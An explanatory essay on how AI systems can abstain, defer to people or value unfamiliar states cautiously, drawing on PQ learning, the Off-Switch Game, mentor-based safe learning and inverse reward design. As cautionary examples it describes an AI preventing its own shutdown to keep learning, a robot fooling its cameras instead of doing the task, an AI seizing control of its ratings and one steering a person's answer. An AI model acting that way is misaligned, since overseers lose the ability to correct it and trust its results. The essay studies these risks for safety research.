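1. From a known class C of candidate classifiers, choose the h that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. Let S contain every possible case.
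2. Search C for a challenger c that agrees with h on the training cases but disagrees with it on as many test cases in S as possible. The score of c is the share of test cases on which the two disagree within S, minus n + 1 times the share of training cases on which they disagree. One disagreement in training therefore costs more than c could gain in the test.
3. If the best score is at most ε, stop and return h and S.
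4. Otherwise, remove from S every case on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true classifier belongs to C and fits the training cases, so it can always serve as a challenger. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test cases, the true classifier would score above ε and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training case, so it rarely rejects new cases from P.

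The method needs the unlabeled test cases because otherwise an adversary could find one mistake and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on SelectiveNet, an earlier system that sets its rejection rule without using the test cases. The system had been trained to recognize handwritten lowercase letters. When the test also included capitals, it rejected mostly capitals and its error rate stayed below 1 percent. Its error rate reached 77 percent when the test instead included thousands of barely altered copies of a few letters it had misread.

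The guarantee depends on how flexible C is. The usual measure is its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of cases that the classifiers in C can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron achieves rej(P) ≤ ε\* and err(Q) ≤ 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + (8/n) ln(16/δ).

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 training cases, ε\* is about 0.10. With 10 million cases it falls to about 0.012. Up to logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like √(d/n), compared with d/n in ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same.

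No algorithm can do better in general, even with more unlabeled test cases. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for every d there are a class C and distributions P and Q such that, for any learner, some true classifier in C makes the expected total of rejections and errors at least a constant times √(d/n).

A small case with d = 1 shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 rare cases, each with probability 1/10,000 under P and 1/100 under Q, so only rare cases occur under Q. Exactly one of them is a "yes", and every other case is a "no". After 10,000 training examples from P, the learner has not seen about 37 of the rare cases, and the "yes" may be among them. If it is, rejecting all 37 adds 0.0037 to rej(P), while answering "no" to all of them adds 0.01 to err(Q). Both are far above d/n, which is 0.0001.

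Computing time is also an obstacle. Earlier PQ algorithms relied on searches that are computationally hard even for very simple classes, as Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. They found faster methods for several classes, but these work only when the training data follow certain standard distributions.

### When most states are new

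The definition of PQ learning limits rejections only under P. Under Q, the number of rejections depends on how different the two distributions are:

rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + TV(P, Q).

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If Q is a mixture of familiar cases from P and entirely new cases, the distance equals the share of new cases. Suppose the system rejects 1 percent of familiar cases:

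| Share of new cases under Q | Upper limit on the share rejected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 101%, which is no limit |

The limit is useful for an AI that occasionally meets an odd case, but not for one that spends most of its time in uncovered states. The true share of rejections can be lower than the limit. For example, if the concept is a range of numbers that includes 3 and 7, every candidate range also includes 5, so the learner can safely classify 5 as inside the range even if 5 was not among its examples.

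Rejectron does less well with the person in the running example. Let the candidates be the 18 extensions on which keeping more features never makes a state worse. The training cases are the two covered states, and the test cases are the six mixed ones. Suppose h counts a person as surviving only if all three features remain. The extension on which any one feature is enough fits the training cases as well as h does but disagrees with h on all six test cases. Rejectron therefore stops after the first round, having rejected every mixed state and no covered state, as the limit allows.

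Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtained a more informative limit by giving each refusal a fixed price α, where a mistake costs 1. Their method chooses its refusals to minimize the worst total cost over all candidates that fit the training data. The average cost is then at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

If 90 percent of cases are new, α is 0.1, d is 10 and n is 100,000, the limit is about 0.094. The limit no longer includes a square root because the method no longer guarantees a low rejection rate under P. But the limit is informative only because someone has already decided how bad a refusal is. A content filter that declines to judge an image might take up a moderator's time, while the harm from an AI declining to judge whether a patient would survive depends on what happens to the patient.

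### Stopping in the middle of a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions. Its learner imitates an expert, using full records of the expert's states and actions in a training environment but only the states the expert passes through in a test environment, where actions may have different effects. For example, a car company might have complete data from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from a new city. The learner produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a rule for when to stop.

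The result is complete if it rarely stops in the training environment. It is sound if its expected costs before stopping in the test environment are at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same stretch. It can be perfectly sound by stopping at once, or perfectly complete by never stopping.

The SeqRejectron algorithm first collects every policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions. It picks one of these to follow and several others as validators. At each step, it checks what the validators would do and stops if any would act differently from the policy it is following.

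A few validators are enough, and the argument for this doesn't depend on the task. If 100 policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry any particular one has at most a 1 in 100 chance of disagreeing with the policy being followed before all the others do. So if the expert's policy were one of the 100, at least one of the other 99 would almost always disagree no later than the expert's did. The expert's policy is unknown, but this argument and a theorem from game theory together give a way of picking validators that works on average against every policy that fits the data.

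With about n training records and n test records, both the stopping rate and the excess cost (as a share of the highest possible cost) shrink like √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. To reach a tolerance of ε, the learner needs on the order of log|Π|/ε² records. This number does not depend directly on the length of the task. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply it by the square of the length, or by 10,000 for a 100-step task. These figures assume experts who always take the same action in a given state at a given step. For experts who act partly at random, even a one-step task can require on the order of 1/ε³ records.

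Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated moon lander. They trained it on 30 landings without wind and gave it the states from 30 landings with wind. With a suitable threshold for disagreement, it almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind.

The main guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the learner stops. An expert pilot ten meters above the ground in a crosswind may be in no danger, but a learner that stops there will crash, and the guarantee doesn't count the crash against it. Goel and colleagues illustrate stopping with a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, but pulling over is also an action that the car has to know how to do safely.

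They also prove a second guarantee, which counts losses to the end of the task, assuming the expert takes over when the learner stops. It rules out the learner steering into a state from which even the expert could not recover. But there may be no expert for states that human concepts do not cover. The method also needs records of the expert acting in the new environment, and no such records exist for life among people who have changed bodies, because nobody has lived it yet.

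### Is there a right answer to learn?

All of these methods assume that every case has a correct label and that the true labeling belongs to a known class. The proofs depend on these assumptions. A unanimous list is right because the true labeling is on it, and Rejectron can stop because the true labeling was among the possible challengers.

The assumption that a correct label exists fits values that a human has but hasn't expressed, such as those of someone who has never mentioned that a new body makes no difference to them. But the class of candidates must still include the human's actual values. Suppose the AI considers only rules on which value rises in proportion to the number of features kept. Only one such rule matches the two covered states, and it gives Option B a value of 6⅔. Since no other candidate remains, the AI reports this number with full confidence, although the human would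 have said 10.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered classes that contain only an approximation to the truth. If the best candidate mislabels a share η of the cases under both P and Q, no learner can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below √(η/8). When η is 1 percent, this bound is about 3.5 percent.

If a value is undetermined, there is no correct label, so an error rate for that state has no meaning. The strict rule of answering only when all candidates agree still makes sense as supervaluation, which does not require any candidate to be correct. Rejectron is less suitable because it stops once no challenger disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test cases, so it may still answer cases that the candidates dispute. This risk is small if one candidate is right, but if none is, the AI presents its own choice as the human's value when it answers a disputed case.

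Feedback does not remove the difficulty. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses ratings such as a thumbs up or down to train a language model to decide when to abstain. The method keeps the share of wrong answers near a chosen level even if an adversary picks the questions. This works for trivia because the correct answers are known. When a person with no prior view of a new body gives it a thumbs up, the rating may create the value it seems to measure.

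### Silence is also a choice

An AI that declines to compare two operations must still decide what to do for the patient, whereas a classifier that declines to label an image has nothing left to do. Suppose Option A, the risky operation, is worth 6, and Option B, the new body, is worth anywhere from 0 to 10. If the AI does neither, the patient will die, which is worth 0.

An AI that ranks one option above another only when every admissible extension does has incomplete preferences. It doesn't prefer A or B, but it isn't indifferent between them either. If it were indifferent, any improvement to A would tip the balance. Raising the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.61 makes the operation worth 6.1, which is still unranked against B. The AI therefore needs a default, a rule for what to do when its preferences give no answer, and the default settles the choice:

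| Default | Result | Largest expected loss, compared with the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The person dies | 10, if B is worth 10 |
| Take the option of known value | Option A | 4, if B is worth 10 |
| Assume the best about the unknown | Option B | 6, if B is worth 0 |
| Toss a coin | Option A or B | 3, if B is worth 0 |

Doing nothing is worse than Option A on every extension, even though it looks neutral. Tossing a coin has the smallest figure in the last column, but few people would accept that as a reason to toss a coin over someone's life. Choosing a default therefore requires its own value judgment, which the AI does not make by staying silent about Option B.

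An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the default can matter. An agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths and wants the one with the lowest cost. It knows that the middle path costs 13 and can work out that the bottom path costs 14. The top path costs 12 plus an amount it cannot infer from its data. The agent provisionally assumes that this amount is zero, tries the top path and finds that it has the lowest cost. An agent that had guessed 2 for the unknown amount would have stayed on the middle path forever. Optimism works here because a bad guess leads to only one higher-cost trip and the agent can then start again, which it could not do after an irreversible operation.

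A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they let others exploit an agent. Call the improved operation A+, worth 6.1. An AI that has planned A+ may accept a swap to B, because the two are unranked, and then a swap from B to A for the same reason. It has now traded A+ for A, which is worse on every extension. Someone could charge it a small fee to swap A back for A+, then repeat the cycle and collect the fee each time, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

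One reply is that the preferences permit these swaps but do not require them, so the AI can adopt a rule that blocks the loss. For example, it might refuse any option worse than one it has already given up, so after swapping A+ for B it would refuse A. This works, but the AI's choices now depend on the order of the offers, even though it learns nothing about the human from them. An AI that began with A+ and swapped it for B then acts as if B were worth more than 6, while one that began with B and swapped it for A+ may act as if B were worth less.

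Alternatively, the AI could keep its current plan unless a new one is better on every extension, in which case it would refuse the first swap. But an AI that started with A and could reach A+ only through B would also refuse to swap A for B and miss a sure improvement, unless it judged the two swaps together as one plan. Incomplete preferences therefore need not lead to sure losses if the AI remembers its past choices or plans ahead. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the resulting choices may still not reflect what the human values.

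Armstrong advises that AIs should by default avoid steering the world into distant situations where human values are ambiguous. An AI planning the future of medicine might improve ordinary surgery before it develops ways to move people into new bodies. It would then seldom have to compare options like A and B. Following this advice requires more than SeqRejectron provides, because the AI must foresee the ambiguity early enough to avoid it.

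The advice to avoid ambiguity works best when there is a good alternative that human concepts cover, such as Option A here. If the ordinary operation had only a 1 percent chance of success, avoiding ambiguity would mean almost certain death. An AI also cannot always avoid ambiguous cases. Some patients already lose part of their memory, and if other people develop body transfers, the AI will have to deal with the results. Choosing avoidance also means judging that unfamiliar states are not worth the risk, and a human might reasonably disagree.

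### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

Abstaining keeps an AI from acting with confidence on a made-up number such as 6⅔. Otherwise, it is only as safe as the default action. A default of doing nothing is reasonably safe for an AI that drafts letters, but it kills the patient in the example and could crash a plane.

How competitive an abstaining system is depends on how many of the states it meets are new. If only 5 percent are new, it may lose very little by abstaining. In the running example, Rejectron declines every state that raises a question, and a rival that guesses would look far more useful until one of its guesses was wrong. Much of the benefit people hope for from advanced AI, such as new medical treatments, may lie in states that present concepts do not cover, so avoiding those states could forfeit much of that benefit even if every refusal is justified.

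When the AI abstains, its claims are very faithful to the human's values, though its actions are less so. If the AI answers only when all candidates agree, and the human accepts those candidates, it never attributes to the human a value they don't hold. But when it takes Option A because A is the default, the choice comes from whoever wrote the default rather than from the human's values, unless the AI lets the human decide.

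## Deferring to the human

An AI that can't rank Options A and B could defer to the human by asking what Option B is worth or by handing over the whole decision. But questions take time and the human may answer them wrongly, so asking can do more harm than good.

### When a question pays for itself

Suppose the AI thinks that Option B, the new body, is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Its average value is then 5, so an AI that doesn't ask the human will choose Option A, the operation, which is worth 6. Now suppose that asking the human lowers the value of either option by 1, and that the human's answer is right with probability p, whatever the true value of B. The AI chooses B if the human says 10 and A if the human says 0.

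| True value of B | Result of a right answer | Result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Option B, worth 10 | Option A, worth 6 |
| 0 | Option A, worth 6 | Option B, worth 0 |

The average result, after paying for the question, is

½ · [10p + 6(1 − p)] + ½ · [6p + 0(1 − p)] − 1 = 5p + 2.

This is more than 6 only if p is above 0.8, so asking is worthwhile only if the human is right more than 80 percent of the time. An infallible human would raise the average from 6 to 8 before the cost of asking, so an answer is worth at most 2. Asking is also worth less when the AI is more confident. If the AI were 90 percent sure that B is worth 10, it would expect 9 from choosing B at once and 9.6 from consulting an infallible human, a gain of 0.6, which is less than the cost of asking.

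Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this calculation in general. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and let the human switch it off. If the human always chooses correctly, announcing the action beats the robot's best alternative by

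min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]},

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. In the running example, Option A takes the place of switching off, so U is 10 − 6 = 4 or 0 − 6 = −6. The two averages are 2 and 3, and the smaller one is the 2 that an infallible answer was worth.

The gain given by the formula is never negative, but it is zero when the robot is certain whether U is positive or negative. With a fallible human, the gain can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Deferring does better in their model of a fallible adult, which assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. That may be true of familiar choices, but someone asked about a new body may have no idea what to say even though a life depends on the answer.

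### A mentor for mistakes that cannot be undone

An AI that works for a long time will face many unfamiliar states, and it cannot learn about all of them by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can ask a mentor to show it what the mentor would do in the current state.

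An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considered only whether an agent could avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. Over a long enough run, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should approach zero.

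The agent must therefore apply the mentor's advice to states where it did not ask. Write μ(s, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π(s) for the action the mentor would take there. The assumption of local generalization is that, for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The right-hand side is L times the distance between the states, so using advice from a nearby state can do only a little harm. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could hold only with a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart.

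Plaut and colleagues proved that even with local generalization and a perfect mentor, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the states into many small sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the local generalization constant L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and in those it can only guess. Each wrong guess has an average chance of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but the agent will make about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

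They therefore also assumed that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, for instance one with a finite VC dimension, provided that the states the agent meets are not too concentrated in a few places. With this assumption, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn high reward and whose actions determine which states they meet later. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state.

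The proof is a chain of three reductions, each turning a solution to one learning problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. Begin with a standard learner that sees the mentor's action after every step and so makes few mistakes. Let it see the mentor's action on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random. It then makes at most about T/k times as many mistakes as the original learner would make in k steps.
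2. Before each action, have the agent look for an earlier state in which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest such state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it goes ahead, and by local generalization a mistake costs at most Lε.
3. Apply the same algorithm to the full problem. Because the agent's mistakes are rare and small, the states it reaches stay close to those the mentor would have reached. If its regret about catastrophe is at most r, its regret about reward is at most (T + 1)r.

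Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each costs T^(−2/(2n+2)). Multiplying these together, and then by T for the last reduction, gives a total regret of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions grows at the same rate. Since the exponent is below 1, both grow more slowly than time, and the agent eventually needs hardly any help. How soon depends on n:

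| Dimensions, n | Exponent | Questions in the first million steps | Steps until only 1% have needed a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 (3%) | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 (53%) | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures come from setting all the constants to 1, so they only show how the bound scales. An AI's world model would probably have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it must measure the distance between states perfectly. They suggest that supplying demonstrations in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

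The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor would wrongly approve an operation, an agent that copies the mentor will perform it and have no regret in the technical sense. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe and suggests that without one, it may be better to avoid the application. An experienced surgeon could be such a mentor for ordinary operations, but nobody has experience of moving people into new bodies. Cohen and Hutter's cautious agents have the same problem because they also rely on a mentor.

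### Teaching the human a new concept

The mentor in these proofs has an action for every state. A real person can judge only what they understand, and an uncovered state may differ from familiar ones in ways they have no concepts for. This problem is easy to miss in the running example, because "body", "memories" and "awareness" are ordinary words. Suppose instead that Option B changed some pattern of brain activity that matters in the AI's model but that nobody has noticed. If the AI asked, "Is it good if the patient survives?", the human would say yes, but they would be thinking of ordinary survival, so the AI would have used its question to get an answer about a covered state.

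The AI could first try to teach the human the missing concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level without studying human games. They searched its neural network for directions of internal activity that explained its plans. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did.

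Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first solved puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
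|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, which is encouraging because they had seen only four examples of each concept. But the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. All four received the teaching, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players were also some of the best in the world, learning about a game they had studied for most of their lives.

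Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's moves win games, but it would be a bad standard for values. They noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then played something else, which counted as a mistake. If a person understood exactly what happens in Option B and still rejected it, the AI would have learned what it needed to know and should not treat the rejection as a failure to learn.

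Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has also proposed naming such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. In a first demonstration, they added words to a language model by training only the words' internal representations. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer and helped show people what that standard was.

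One objection is that a long description in ordinary language would work as well as a new word. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such descriptions are too clumsy to build on, just as it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of using the word "house". Another objection is that machine concepts will come to match ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to diverge once machines surpass us, leaving people with more and more to learn. They also concede that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that people can learn only concepts they can grasp with some help.

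A new word also helps with questions about value. If the AI called the result of Option B "survival", the human might give it a value of 10 out of habit. An unfamiliar word would remind them that they have not yet decided what the result is worth.

The teaching may still influence that decision. Suppose one lesson about body transfer shows patients waking up and embracing their families, while another shows the old body dying on the next table. Both could be accurate. If the human would say 10 after the first lesson and 0 after the second, the answer depends on who chose the examples. People also learn the concept of consent from others, and their views about it are still their own, so a taught concept doesn't always corrupt the judgments made with it. It is more useful to check whether the human's judgment stays the same after they see the opposing side's lesson. The AI could have supporters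 and opponents of body transfer each choose examples, without revealing its own estimate. Stable answers would then be good evidence of a value the human already had, although all the lessons might share a bias nobody noticed.

### What makes an answer right

The 80 percent threshold assumes that B has a true value for the human to report. If the value is undetermined, p has no meaning.

If the human's answer determines what is right, the AI is rewarded for persuading the human to like new bodies. Under this definition, p is 1, the average result of asking is 7, and asking always beats choosing A. But the AI could do even better by phrasing the question so that the human says yes. B would then be worth 10, leaving 9 after the deduction for asking.

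A safer claim is that an answer is acceptable if it fits the human's other judgments and nobody steered them toward it. The human can still make a mistake by this standard. For example, they might accept that keeping more features never makes a state worse, and then rank Option C, which loses awareness as well as the body, above Option B. But 10 and 0 could both be acceptable answers for B, and neither would be more accurate.

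An AI should also accept "I can't say that either is better" as an answer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who sends an AI their preferences, for instance about risotto recipes. In one version, the human picks both options when the difference in value is too small to notice. In another, the human has several utility functions, and each option is better by some of them. If an AI made such a person choose only one option, it would learn something false about their preferences.

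If the human does choose, the AI has a good reason to follow the choice, because the decision is about the human's own life, or their patient, and so belongs to them. The reason is no longer that the human is a reliable source of information.

### When the AI expects to learn nothing more

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot defers only because it can learn from the human's decision. Critics have objected that such a robot will stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more, a problem known as fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports an exchange about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and of both mentor papers.

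In the post's example, an AI believes humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. Letting the programmer switch it off seems better than guessing, because the humans will then pursue what they really want. But the AI could instead prevent the shutdown, find out which of the two humans want, and make that. Humans want neither, but the AI never considered this possibility, so no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth.

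Russell replied that this AI is certain of something false only because its designers gave the humans' real values a probability of zero. An AI that began with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. Even if that range left out the exact truth, the AI might settle on something so close that people got 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve by themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, when more information isn't worth the effort of getting it. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to have settled far from human values by then. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but that AI would still not let them correct it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement comes down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model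 of human values that nothing can correct.

One might also object that the argument gives too little weight to humans' ability to repair the AI after a shutdown and use it again. But an AI that trusts its own conclusions will see no need for repairs. People could instead build an off switch that works regardless of what the AI expects to learn, which would protect them without giving the AI any reason to consult them.

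For uncovered states, how strong the objection is depends on the kind of gap. If the human has a value that they haven't expressed, and the AI's candidates include it, the AI may stop asking because it has found the answer, which is harmless. If the candidates leave it out, the AI may be confidently wrong. For example, the AI that only counted features was confident in its estimate of 6⅔, so it would choose B over A without asking, even if the human would have said 0.

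If the value is undetermined, the objection holds even for an AI that has made no mistake. The AI may correctly conclude that there is no fact left to learn, and then act on an average of the remaining extensions. As with the 18 extensions, that average can depend on how finely the AI divides the features. Uncertainty about the human's values therefore can't be the only reason to defer. Designers could require the AI to get consent before it brings about an uncovered state, whether or not it expects to learn anything. They would then have to make sure it didn't look for ways around the rule.

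### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

Deferring can make the AI about as safe as the human it defers to, provided it recognizes the unfamiliar state, asks before doing anything irreversible, and can wait safely for the answer. If a patient needs surgery within a minute, there is no time for a lesson about body transfer, so the AI would have to fall back on one of the defaults it uses when abstaining.

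The human time required is a serious problem for competitiveness. An AI that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours. In the ten-dimensional case above, it would ask about 534,000 questions in that time. One person answering a question a minute would need more than four years of full-time work. People who hurry to keep up will make more mistakes, and if they are right less than 80 percent of the time, questions like the one about Option B are no longer worth asking.

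The AI can save time by asking about kinds of states instead of single cases. Once a person understands what a new body involves, one considered judgment could cover all of their decisions about such operations. Teaching the concept takes longer than asking one question, but it saves time overall if the concept applies to many decisions and doesn't splinter again.

Deferring to the human is the most faithful option when they already have a view and understand the question. When they have no view, deferring at least lets them form one, so whoever wrote the default doesn't make the choice for them. How much that view is their own then depends on how the AI explained the options.

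## Conservative concepts and worst-case valuation

People don't have time to judge every unfamiliar state for an AI. The AI could instead judge these cases itself, cautiously. It might refuse to count an unfamiliar case as an instance of whatever it has to produce, or it might give the case the lowest value the evidence allows. In the running example, either method values Option B, the new body, at 0, so the AI chooses Option A, the operation, which is worth 6.

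### Narrow boundaries

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the first method with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits | Is it simple? |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes |
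| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly less so |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will pick the first. A conservative concept admits as few cases as possible while staying reasonably simple, so it would be the second or third. The fourth rule is even narrower, but an AI that used it could never produce a new instance.

In Arbital's burrito problem, an AI sees five burritos and five other objects, and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. If nobody thought to include a burrito containing botulinum toxin among the bad examples, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. Adding that example may not help much, because the AI might learn to avoid botulinum and still use ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow rule admits only things very much like the five good examples. None of those was poisonous, so the rule should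 exclude all poisons, including ones that nobody listed.

Penalizing false positives, which ordinary machine learning already allows, is not enough to make a learner's concept conservative. A commenter on Arbital's article suggests making that penalty 100 times as large as the one for misses. But "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven numbers in the game, so its penalty would still be zero. A penalty for known mistakes also can't exclude a poison that nobody labeled. The learner's score must also get worse as its concept gets larger.

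The AI must draw its boundary around burritos rather than images of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays a case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to get the block into a position it recognized as in the slot. The robot put the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, although the block was far from it. The team apparently fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions.

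The narrow boundary for "the person survives" requires all three features, because every survivor the human has met had all three. Only one of the eight states has them all.

### Familiar plans

Conservative planning extends the same idea to the AI's methods. To make a burrito, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than assemble one with nanomachines. This can catch problems that the goal concept misses. Suppose an AI has to paint cars pink, and a rule meant to limit its side effects has a loophole. The rule might allow a plan to take stars apart for more cars and paint, but conservative planning could still catch the plan because that step is so unusual.

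When only an unusual plan will work, the AI could flag the unusual step and show it to a person before going ahead. A surgeon reviewing a plan for Option B might see a single flagged line, "move the patient into a new body". Flagging takes less of people's time than asking about every decision, but the surgeon can still be wrong or misled, like any other mentor.

### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) thinks the burrito problem conflates two situations. In the first, designers hope that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended. In the second, they have a test that they could run, given enough time, and they only need the AI to avoid mistakes about its result. Christiano feels hopeless about the first situation. He sees little need for special work on conservative concepts in the second, because an AI rewarded for passing the test can learn for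 itself to produce things that are definitely burritos.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from samples seems much simpler than defining an ideal test. A real test might miss poisons unknown to its builders, or the AI might seize control of the ratings. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If designers run the judge on 1 percent of the burritos, it can use 50 times the maker's resources per burrito and increase total resource use by only half. But he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

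Toxicologists can test for poison, but the only test for a new body is whether the human values the result. If the human has a view but hasn't expressed it, testing means asking them, and so deferring to them. If the value is undetermined, there is no verdict for the judge to reach or intended generalization for the AI to find. The AI can still use a narrow concept in that case, because using one doesn't require guessing how the human would extend the old concept.

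### The worst reward that fits the evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) expresses this kind of caution mathematically. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on the lava-free maps she had in mind. The robot should therefore treat what she wrote as evidence of what she wants, and consider both functions possible.

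The reward for a path is w · φ, where φ counts features of the path, such as squares of grass, and w gives each feature a weight. If Alice's true weights are w\*, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(k · w\* · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows w̃ on the training maps, and k measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w\*. With no lava on the training maps, the lava count in φ̃ is zero, so the evidence leaves the weight on lava completely open.

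The robot draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. Maximizing the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as treating the average weights as certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where lava covered 5 percent of the ground. Their cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could easily mistake some lava for a target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because it had to find weights that explained behavior planned on the program's labels and also work out how uncertain those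 weights were. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both recognized.

In the running example, the evidence fixes only the values of the state with all three features (10) and the state with none (0). Each of the six mixed states is worth 0 under at least one of the 18 extensions that meet the human's condition, so worst-case valuation gives all six a value of 0. The narrow concept gives the same values, because it requires all three features.

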